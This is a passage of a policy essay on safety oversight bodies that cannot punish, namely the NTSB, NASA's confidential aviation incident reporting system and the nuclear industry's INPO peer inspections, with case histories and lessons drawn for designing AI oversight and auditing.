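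The Board also grades the responses to its own recommendations, and it may accept an alternative that it didn't ask for. Generous grading would make it look more effective, but it also has a reason to be strict, since an "unacceptable" grade is one of its few ways to put pressure on anyone. After a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and 49 people died, the Board sent the FAA 11 recommendations. The FAA carried out most of them. Featherston and colleagues report that the Board closed two as unacceptable because the FAA had applied the changes to airlines but not to other flights for hire. A more lenient grader could easily have accepted those responses. An outside team could regrade a random sample to find out whether the grades are too generous or too strict overall, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings.

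Even if the grades were perfectly fair, the rate would give a new instruction about a lock ring the same weight as a redesign of every airliner's fuel tank. The rate also excludes changes that companies make before the Board issues a formal recommendation. The Board calls these changes safety actions and counted 356 of them in 2025, including 320 in aviation. After a train hit the end of the track at a station in Norristown, Pennsylvania, for example, the local transit authority worked with the investigators and cut the approach speed at such stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour. Some of these companies would surely have acted after an accident anyway.

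### TWA Flight 800

The investigation of TWA Flight 800 was the hardest test of the party system and the Board's patience. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. After four years, the Board concluded that fuel vapour in the nearly empty centre tank had exploded. A short circuit outside the tank most likely ignited it, but the investigators could not be certain.

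Air-conditioning equipment beneath the tank had helped to heat the vapour. A 1980 Boeing study of the military 747 dealt with this heating, but the investigators did not get it until 1999. The Board lacked the study for most of the investigation, whether because somebody hid it or because nobody connected it with the crash.

The RAND Corporation, which the Board had hired to review its methods, criticised the party system at about this time. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone, but their employer may face enormous claims if the investigation blames its design. RAND thought this conflict of interest was most serious in complicated accidents with a lot of money at stake, which are also the ones where the Board most needs help. It recommended that the Board draw more on outside experts, such as those in universities and government laboratories.

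The parties should remain part of investigations, because a small agency could not replace their knowledge and an airline that helps to uncover a fault can begin to fix it the same week. RAND proposed adding independent experts who could question what the parties said. The power to demand design data, which the agency gained only in 2024, also helps it check their accounts. An AI oversight body would probably depend similarly on developers' staff, and it would need outside specialists who could tell when an explanation was incomplete.

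Fixing the tanks took longer than investigating the crash. In December 1996 the Board asked the FAA to stop airliners from flying with explosive vapour in their tanks. One solution was to fill the empty space with nitrogen, which does not support a fire. Advisory groups with many industry members told the FAA that this would cost too much. FAA engineers then developed a simpler and cheaper system, and in July 2008, 12 years after the crash, the agency issued a rule that gave airlines several more years to modify their existing aircraft. In 2001, seven years before the rule, the centre tank of a parked Thai Airways 737 had exploded in Bangkok, killing a crew member.

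In the model, the Board's advice succeeded mainly because the regulator's engineers reduced the cost, C, by designing a cheaper system. The Board helped by keeping the question open for more than a decade, but it could not design that system or require anyone to install it.

### Costs that the Board need not count

The FAA has a reasonable defence of its slowness. Randy Babbitt, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston and colleagues that its proposed rules must go through the White House budget office with a cost-benefit analysis, while the Board can recommend whatever it sees fit. The FAA said it takes the Board's recommendations seriously and "agrees with the vast majority." Featherston and colleagues searched the letters about recommendations that had received unacceptable responses, and found the word "cost" in 90 and references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29.

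If the Board considers only safety and the FAA has to consider everything else too, the FAA will sometimes be right to refuse the Board's recommendations. An advantage of this division of labour is that the public sees what the investigators think would be safest before anyone weighs safety against other concerns.

But the defence is weaker for rare disasters. The benefit of preventing one depends on how likely it is, which is hard to estimate from a handful of past explosions. The cost can be just as uncertain, as it was for the fuel tanks. An agency that rejects a recommendation because of a cost estimate should therefore have to reconsider it when the technology gets cheaper.

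Since 2016 the Board has asked the FAA to require all charter, air taxi and similar operators to install flight data recorders and monitor the data. The FAA has refused, and the Board has repeated the request five times after further crashes. At least 19 people died in those crashes, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the eight others on his helicopter in 2020. Recorders help operators notice risky flying before it leads to a crash, but nobody can say how many of these people would have lived if the FAA had agreed.

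### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. On 7 March, 37 days later, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA because it had found too little separation between helicopters on one route and aircraft using one of the airport's runways. According to the NTSB, the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

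This recommendation was easier to adopt than the one on fuel tanks for several reasons. The FAA controls the airspace and could move helicopters without asking manufacturers to redesign anything. The deaths had occurred a few miles from Congress and were still in the news. The FAA had also restricted helicopters in the area within days of the crash, so the Board was asking it to make permanent something it had already begun. The FAA's quick response is good evidence that a regulator will listen to advice that is inexpensive to follow, specific and tied to a recent disaster, but only weak evidence of how much the Board's intervention added.

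More troubling, the danger had been visible in existing records. Using incident reports and tracking data, the Board's staff counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Aircraft routinely fly close together around a busy airport, so not all of the 15,214 were near misses, but the 85 should have worried anyone who reviewed the data.

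The Board held a three-day hearing in the summer of 2025 and finished its investigation in January 2026. It attributed the collision largely to the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and had failed to review the route or act on earlier warnings. It also criticised the practice of relying on pilots to see and avoid one another. Its other recommendations extended well beyond this route. Some, such as wider use of cockpit equipment that displays nearby aircraft, are the kind that need a new rule or an act of Congress, and are likely to proceed at a pace closer to that of the fuel-tank changes.

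The Board had powers that most advisory bodies lack, and it used them well after 67 people died. But its duty to investigate starts with an accident, and the 85 close encounters were not accidents. Someone has to collect and study such events before one leads to an accident, and that often depends on whether pilots and controllers are willing to report them.

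## Confidential reports collected by a body that cannot punish

People who report a near miss often have to admit their own mistake. In aviation, the agency best placed to remove the danger can usually also suspend the reporter's licence, so it may feel safer to say nothing. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is meant to avoid this problem by having pilots, controllers and other aviation workers send their reports to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, which has no power to discipline them. ASRS is probably the best example of an oversight body that benefits from being unable to punish anyone.

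### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, on instruments. A controller cleared it for the approach, and the crew thought this meant they could descend at once to 1,800 feet. That altitude was safe only closer to the airport. The aircraft hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported the incident through an anonymous scheme United had started that January, and the airline warned its own pilots. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United had no system for passing the warning to other airlines, and the crash showed that the industry needed one.

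But the FAA had received warnings too, including a July 1970 letter from TWA itself that called confusion about approach clearances potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it the following June. TWA's pilots could have learned of United's near miss through a reporting system, but such a system could not have made the FAA deal with a danger it already knew about.

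Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA set up its own reporting scheme. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them, and to waive penalties for many violations. Reynard, who later directed ASRS, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon had misgivings about sending such sensitive information to an enforcement agency. By August the FAA had signed an agreement with NASA, which began taking reports on 15 April 1976.

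The FAA had already promised not to punish people on the basis of their reports. NASA mainly helped by making that promise believable, because once the reports went to NASA, the FAA no longer saw the names.

### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report, on paper or online. The form includes an identification strip with the sender's name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Most analysts are current or retired pilots, controllers or mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

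If a report describes a crime, NASA forwards it, with the name, to the Justice Department and the FAA. Accident reports go to the NTSB and the FAA, also with the name. For all other reports, an analyst may phone the sender to clarify details. NASA then removes the names of people and companies, returns the identification strip to the sender with a date stamp, and keeps no copy of the strip. It eventually destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that there has been no breach of confidentiality since NASA took over.

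When a report describes an urgent hazard, the analysts send an alert without names to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA or an airport. They may not check the report with other witnesses, so they pass on an allegation for somebody else to investigate.

The reporter gets two legal protections. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still learn of the violation in another way. It can then record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if all of these conditions hold:

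- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip is the proof. The FAA can still record a violation, so anyone who uses the waiver generally cannot use it again for five years.

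In *Administrator v. Simmons*, a pilot did not qualify for the waiver because he had deliberately flown into cloud without activating his instrument flight plan, according to the law firm Shackelford. In *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Wiener of a federal appeals court reversed the NTSB's decision to deny another pilot the waiver and threw out his 60-day suspension.

### What has changed because of the reports

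NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and issued more than 8,150 alerts. It says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, but it received 8,846 in February 2026. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 246 reports.

Alerts were much more common at the start. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an account of the first quarter's work, counted 130 alert bulletins from 1,464 reports, about one for every 11. The FAA and others had responded to 108 of the bulletins. Early reporters may have exposed many obvious hazards that nobody had written down before. More people may also now report routine errors to get the waiver, which would make the total number of reports a poor measure of how much NASA learns.

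Some alerts lead to quick repairs. In 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport responded to an alert about confusing taxiway markings by promising to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and it arranged to correct them. Both fixes were cheap, and neither recipient had much reason to resist.

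NASA also says ASRS contributed considerably to the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and was key to developing crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share decisions. These claims are plausible because the reports describe how crews get distracted or misunderstand one another, which is hard to learn from wreckage. But other organisations were also working on these problems, and the FAA made the cockpit rule binding. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

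### What the reports cannot show or do

People choose whether to report, so the reports are not a random sample. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of them in February 2026, while controllers and mechanics sent about 3% each. Controllers also have a separate reporting programme. NASA does not verify the reports, and fewer than 20% enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Like reports to Britain's Yellow Card scheme for suspected drug reactions, these reports can reveal a danger without showing how common it is.

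AviatorDB's press release *Federal Data Shows 61% Surge in Near-Misses* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of measuring danger from voluntary reports. AviatorDB analysed ASRS reports and NTSB accident records and announced that near mid-air collisions had risen 61% since 2019. It argued that traffic could not explain the rise, since airline activity in 2024 was only 5.5% above its 2019 level. But if people had reported 10% of these events in 2019 and 16.1% later, the number of reports would have risen by 61% with no increase in danger. Flying may well have become more dangerous, but voluntary reports cannot establish by how much. The number of reports can also fall for reasons that have little to do with safer practices, as in 2020, when it dropped by 39% because the pandemic kept many aircraft on the ground.

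NASA cannot make anyone act on a report. In March 2026 an Air Canada plane hit a fire truck that a controller had cleared to cross a runway at LaGuardia Airport in New York, killing two pilots. *‘Please do something’* (Ellis and Hicken, 2026) found at least a dozen ASRS reports about hazards at LaGuardia from the previous two years. In one, from July 2024, a copilot described being cleared to cross a runway while another aircraft was landing. A controller stopped the plane just in time. The following summer, another pilot complained that controllers were "pushing the line" and begged somebody to do something.

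Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. People report close calls at many busy airports, so a dozen reports in two years do not prove that LaGuardia was unusually dangerous. Still, the copilot had described an error much like the one that preceded the crash. NASA could pass on the warning, but the FAA had to decide whether to change anything. A National Academies review similarly found that the FAA and the Army had done too little about recurring risks before the 2025 Washington collision, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

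### Whether candour requires a body that cannot punish

People may trust NASA because it cannot punish them, but the waiver would be worthless if the FAA had no power to impose penalties. Suppose a pilot has broken a rule by mistake. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the FAA will find out on its own, and that a suspension would cost her $20,000. If an unprotected report made the suspension certain, her expected losses would be as follows.

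| Protection for reporters | If she stays silent | If she reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| FAA may not use the report | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| FAA may not use the report and waives the penalty | $2,000 | $0 |

These hypothetical figures show how the two protections differ. The bar on using the report removes the extra risk of being honest. The waiver makes honesty the better option for the pilot, even one who does not care about helping others. If the FAA could not suspend anyone, every figure in the table would be zero, and a reporting scheme would have to rely on goodwill.

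Reynard thought a scheme could conceivably succeed on goodwill without the waiver, but he considered the bar on using reports essential. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, but ASRS still grew from about 400 reports a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. This suggests that the scheme did not need the original, more generous terms, but it does not show that people would keep reporting with no waiver at all. By the mid-1990s, more than 70% of reports included admissions of human error. These admissions do not reveal why people reported, because a conscientious pilot and one who only wanted protection would both have reason to admit a mistake.

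Denmark offers a more direct test because its scheme sends reports to the regulator. A law that took effect in August 2001 makes it illegal not to report an incident, forbids the authorities to disclose reports, and protects people from prosecution based on reports they filed. After two years there had been "a clear improvement in reporting", according to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. People will therefore report to a regulator if the law stops it from using their reports against them. But Denmark introduced the duty and the protections together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. The law also relies on penalties, since officials who breach confidentiality face punishment, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

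Before the new law, publicity had discouraged incident reporting in Denmark. In 1997 freedom-of-information rules forced the regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007).

Something similar happened in the Netherlands after a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off in Amsterdam in 1998 because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers then sent in half as many incident reports, according to Moxon, and the head of the Dutch air traffic control service said it was still suffering the effects.

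Both accounts come from aviation agencies that wanted more reports, and neither rules out other causes, but a fall of about half in both cases is hard to dismiss. In the Dutch case, the threat came from the criminal courts, so reporting to an organisation that could not punish them would not have protected controllers. Hudson points out in *Drawing the Line* that people also stay silent because they might look unprofessional or have to bring bad news to their superiors.

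Voluntary schemes usually operate alongside compulsory ones. Paylor (2007) describes compulsory reporting to the British regulator as the top layer of a larger system. Britain has also had a separate confidential scheme since 1982. Americans who file with NASA must still make any other reports that the law requires. Reynard argued that compulsory schemes may collect more reports, but more superficial ones. He had an interest in the question because he ran a voluntary scheme, but his argument makes sense, since a regulator can require a pilot to report that she flew too low but can much less easily make her explain candidly what she was thinking.

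Companies also report to an agency that can punish them. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), airlines and manufacturers can disclose their own apparent violations directly to the agency. A company might do so because it expects the FAA to find out anyway, which is another way enforcement power can encourage candour.

An AI body without enforcement power could promise its sources confidentiality, but it could not offer them a waiver of penalties unless some regulator could impose them. It would also have to protect sources from their employers, who may be a greater threat to engineers than the government is. Near-miss reporting for AI, which several proposals include, would therefore need legal limits on who can obtain the reports.

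When reports are kept secret, people who could remove a hazard may never hear of it. Todd Hauptli, who heads an association of airport executives, told a Senate hearing that others sometimes withhold safety information from airports for fear that public-records laws will expose it, according to AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don’t Talk About*. NASA reduces this problem by publishing accounts of hazards without names. That works well when thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. Only a few companies train frontier AI models, so an account detailed enough to be useful might reveal which company it came from, and perhaps which team.

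## Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The companies that run American nuclear plants are also few enough to recognise one another in an anonymous report, so they name the troubled plants, but only among themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the companies founded and pay for, inspects each plant with the help of engineers from other companies, then tells all the chief executives the plant's score. INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor, and it keeps its reports on individual plants from the public.

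### Why the utilities wanted inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its emergency cooling had started as designed, but the operators cut the flow to a trickle, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. A presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

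This was bad news for every other utility, because badly prepared operators might be on shift anywhere. If a particular valve or pump had been to blame, companies with different equipment could have told the public that their plants were safe. INPO's founders later told the NRC that by May 1979 many people in the industry had seen that they needed a way to help one another focus on safety. Kemeny's commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded INPO in December 1979.

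A hypothetical example shows why they were willing to police one another. Suppose an accident would cost the plant's owner $1 billion and each of 25 other utilities $200 million in lost business and stricter rules. A repair that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point is then worth $10 million to the owner but $60 million to the industry as a whole. If the repair costs $30 million, the owner has a financial reason to skip it, and the other 25 companies have a financial reason to press for it. If the accident would also do $10 billion of harm to the public, the repair would be worth making at any cost up to $160 million, but the industry would have no financial reason to press for it above $60 million. Companies that inspect one another can therefore be expected to correct only part of the underinvestment in safety.

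US law gives nuclear companies a further reason to care about one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damages from an accident at any large reactor exceed that reactor's liability insurance, the owners of all large reactors must help pay them. The act also limits the companies' total liability, so they have less financial reason to consider the full harm a very large accident could cause.

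### From the site visit to the chief executives' meeting

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO then had about 400 employees, including about 60 on long-term loan from utilities, and a yearly budget of about $100 million. It matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. Its board consisted of senior executives, mostly chief executives of utilities.

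INPO evaluated each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were working engineers and managers who joined for that one inspection. The last group could not come from the company under inspection. The team spent about two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two more agreeing on its conclusions.

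The inspectors compared what they saw with INPO's performance objectives, which describe good practice in broad terms. One objective in use in 1985 was for managers to monitor and assess the plant's activities to improve its operation. The inspectors recorded observations, drew a finding from them and recommended a remedy. They also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged checklists to avoid a habit of ticking boxes, but broad objectives leave more room for argument about whether a plant has met them.

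INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. Each autumn INPO's president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner INPO announced only the sites with a 1, an honour that one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

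In the model of why companies follow advice, other chief executives are almost certain to learn of a bad grade, but the public is very unlikely to. INPO therefore depends on executives caring what a few dozen of their peers think of them. Those peers may also lend experienced managers to a struggling plant, which makes INPO's advice easier to follow.

INPO still visits plants but now also monitors their data continuously. Companies can use INPO's digital platform to compare their own reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." INPO relies on its members' agreement for this access, without the legal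 rights that the NRC has.

### The insurer and the regulator

A poor grade can also cost money. US utilities insure their reactors against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL provides essentially all of this insurance in the United States, according to the rating agency AM Best in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). A company that lost its cover would have few other insurers to turn to.

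The National Commission reported in 2011 that NEIL charged lower premiums for sites with top INPO grades. NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. NEIL also required its members to belong to INPO or show how they would obtain equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried the second option. Camacho reported in April 2026 that insurers still use INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. It is unclear how much a bad grade adds to the premium, but losing cover would be far more serious. Federal rules require reactor owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up after an accident, so this private sanction depends partly on the law.

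The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over one hundred interviews. Officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island each utility behaved like an "independent barony". He describes how INPO replaced this with what he calls communitarian regulation, in which the utilities came to share ideas about how a responsible operator behaves and executives pressed one another to live up to them. The chemical industry hoped for something similar from Responsible Care, but that program had no outside inspectors to tell executives which of their peers were falling short.

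Rees does not claim that peer pressure is enough by itself. The NRC licenses every reactor and can close it, so a utility that defies INPO risks trouble with the NRC. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. Executives may therefore talk about pride and professional standards while knowing that the NRC will act if these fail. Interviews with them are better evidence of how they see their duties than of what they would have done without a regulator.

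### Peach Bottom

The history of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, helps separate INPO's influence from the NRC's. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described much of that history in a confidential letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and 26 open issues |
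| December 1985 | INPO finds 25 open issues and gives the plant a 5, the lowest grade |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticises the managers as ineffective and defensive |
| October 1986 | INPO finds 23 open issues and raises the grade to 4 |
| November 1986 | The NRC's chairman privately warns the company's chief executive |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
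| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board |
| April 1989 | The NRC allows the plant to restart |

INPO's inspectors had seen poor discipline for themselves. Their notes from 1985 describe a technical adviser who kicked a control-room operator behind the knee, making his legs buckle. Two supervisors had the chance to reprimand the adviser but did not. INPO told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low" and that managers were unwilling to confront poor work.

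The plant also easily disregarded INPO's advice. In December 1983 INPO warned utilities about mistakes in handling control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. It later sent a fuller report, but Peach Bottom's operations engineer removed it from the operators' required reading, and nobody outside the plant could have made the engineer put it back. In March 1986 operators at the plant mishandled the control rods. Reading the report might not have prevented this, since an INPO employee who looked into the event doubted that a lack of training had been a major cause.

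According to the National Commission, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom went on operating for more than a year after receiving one in 1985. The NRC's warnings in 1986 also failed, even though the agency could close the plant. Having a regulator in the background therefore does not ensure that managers will listen to an advisory body, though supporters of such bodies sometimes assume it does. Peach Bottom's managers apparently either doubted that the NRC would act or thought the problems were not bad enough to make it act.

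The NRC finally acted on a tip. It found that operators on the night shift had been sleeping on duty for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's letter gives a different account. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when nothing improved they told the NRC. INPO had recognised the weak supervision years earlier, but Pate's chronology doesn't mention the sleeping until the day of the shutdown. Operators are unlikely to doze off in front of visiting inspectors, so an evaluation every year or two is a poor way to catch them.

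The shutdown order did not immediately change the managers' minds. The company asked INPO to assemble a panel of experienced people from INPO and other utilities, but then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with the panel. In August 1987, INPO told a committee of the board that the plan put most of the blame on the plant and its operators and left corporate management unchanged. The NRC rejected the company's approach at a public meeting in September. The chief operating officer said afterwards that the reaction was about what he had expected.

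In December INPO and the panel asked to see the company's own investigation of the sleeping. The company refused INPO's request. Pate telephoned and insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts, but he had no legal right to them. After a long conversation, the company let one INPO manager read the material, about seven inches of interview records, at its headquarters. At least one interviewee had described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others mentioned video games and rubber-band fights. Pate concluded that the company had understated the problem to INPO and the panel.

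In January 1988 Pate wrote to the board, complaining that the company had removed or disciplined people at the plant while nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have faced consequences. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's other owners and senior officials at the NRC. This was the kind of escalation through allies that Braithwaite describes. Pate could not punish the managers himself, so he informed the people who could dismiss them, raise the company's premiums or keep the plant closed.

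Several top executives lost their jobs. In 1988 the NRC's chairman, Zech, told Congress that the company needed substantial changes at all levels. The company also faced a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). In April 1989 the NRC voted 3 to 0 to let the plant restart (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

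The shutdown gave the board a reason to act that two years of bad grades had not. The company was losing the plant's output while the reactors were idle, and it could not restart them without satisfying the NRC. INPO probably influenced what the board changed, because it argued early and in detail that senior management was at fault. But the NRC reached a similar view and was pressing the company at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the change each caused. The National Commission reports that other utilities still took the case as proof of INPO's power, which may have made them quicker to follow its advice.

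### Better performance and its possible causes

According to Claims Journal (2010), a year after Three Mile Island American reactors ran about 60% of the time, and in the three years to 2010 they ran more than 90% of the time. Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much less frequent. They are a useful measure of safety because each one means that something went wrong, and they are common enough to count.

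INPO very likely contributed. According to Camacho, a 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told him that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. This makes A, the company's own benefit from following the advice, unusually large. A utility that maintains its pumps properly is safer and also sells more electricity. Much of INPO's success may therefore come from helping companies do what was already profitable.

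Several other changes could also explain the trend. The NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency procedures after Three Mile Island. Utilities learned to refuel faster and less often, which increases the time a reactor runs but does not necessarily make it safer. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and large companies that specialised in nuclear power bought plants from smaller companies. An owner that sold power at market prices had a stronger reason to keep its reactors running.

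Closing poor performers also raises the average, even if no reactor improves. If 100 reactors run 70% of the time on average and the ten worst, which run 40% of the time, close for good, the average for the rest is 73%. Several poor performers closed in the 1990s. Their closure can explain only a small part of the rise from 60% to over 90%, but it adds to the effect of the other causes.

Researchers cannot judge INPO by comparing members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care, because every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. The large improvement and its timing are consistent with INPO having a substantial effect, but they would look much the same if regulation and commercial pressure had caused most of the improvement.

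### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, never designed to hold the pressure, was keeping the cooling water in. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost water rapidly and depended on its emergency systems.

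The leak at Davis-Besse had gone on for years. Staff had seen rust and deposits of boric acid, and the company had put off cleaning and inspecting the reactor lid properly. INPO's evaluations during those years did not find the damage. INPO later sensibly asked all its members to examine their own safety cultures, but its earlier visits to Davis-Besse were meant to find that kind of weakness.

The NRC also failed at Davis-Besse, even though it had enforcement power and inspectors stationed at the plant. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency made this decision partly to limit the owner's financial losses. Both bodies had come to trust information from the company, so a lack of enforcement power does not fully explain the failure.

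Camacho notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding, by which the industry means none on the scale of Three Mile Island. But that record doesn't show how close plants have come to an accident. It would be the same even if the lining at Davis-Besse had been only just strong enough.

In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear companies from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which began its peer reviews in the early 1990s. Its more than 120 members operate over 430 reactors, according to *our history*, an industry account of INPO and WANO. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a member.

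In 2002 Tepco admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. Peer review had not exposed this. As at Peach Bottom, the regulator learned of it from someone who had worked at the plant for General Electric. In 2008 Tepco's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the ground around the oldest reactors was only 10 metres above the sea. The company did not raise its defences. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

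WANO's reviews at that time dealt mainly with how people operated and maintained their plants and much less with whether the design could survive an extreme event. A visiting team could have given Tepco's control-room crews good marks without considering the height of the sea wall. WANO also lacked the support that INPO has. No insurer like NEIL tied cover to WANO membership, and its members worked under dozens of regulators, some of them weak. After the disaster, the members agreed to more frequent reviews that would also cover parts of plant design. International government inspectors had also visited Japan, and their power to compel action was similarly limited.

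The Fukushima disaster also confirmed the idea behind INPO, since it hurt nuclear companies around the world and hastened Germany's exit from nuclear power. But companies can know that they share a danger without knowing which of them will cause it. The 25 utilities in the earlier example will press for a repair only if somebody has noticed the fault.

Newcomers may not feel they share the danger. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join, and one said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled its approach to small reactors. AI developers might be just as hesitant if they do not expect to suffer for one another's accidents.

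A respected industry body can also weaken the regulator it depends on. In 1987 an NRC official complained that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself", according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO. In 2026 Nieh defended a plan to reduce NRC inspections partly by arguing that the industry's safety culture was extremely robust. He may be right about the culture, but if companies follow INPO's advice partly because they fear the NRC, their good behaviour is weak evidence that the country needs less NRC oversight.

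### The case for and against secrecy

People who live near a reactor bear much of the risk but cannot find out the grade INPO gives it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes said that INPO's inspections lack rigour and has asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial. Outsiders have little evidence to judge this. A campaign group asked to see reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them.

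INPO's defenders reply that secrecy makes people candid. A plant manager who expects to read the inspectors' conclusions in a newspaper, or hear them from a lawyer after an accident, will volunteer less information. The inspectors might also soften their language to spare a colleague public disgrace. This is plausible, because incident reports in Denmark fell after the regulator had to disclose their contents. However, those reports came from individuals, while INPO deals with companies that have their own lawyers.

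In its private reports on Peach Bottom, INPO told the chief executive plainly that his managers avoided confronting bad work, and it is hard to imagine it being so blunt in a published report. Yet the promise of confidentiality did not make the company open with INPO, which had to argue to see the interview records. And because the grades were private, the managers could tolerate them for more than two years without having to explain themselves to customers or neighbours.

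INPO's findings are also not completely secret. The insurer sees the grades and the NRC hears about serious problems, so two outsiders with power over the company know some of what the inspectors found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI, in which auditors would publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. If AI developers copied INPO's private meetings but no insurer or regulator could see the results, competitors would be the only outsiders who knew that a company was dangerous.

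Even with those outsiders informed, the public has to trust that the grades mean something. INPO could solve much of this problem by releasing its grades after ten years. By then, the grades would embarrass few managers still in their posts, and researchers could check whether the plants with bad grades had gone on to have more trouble than the others.

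## International inspectors who depend on states to act

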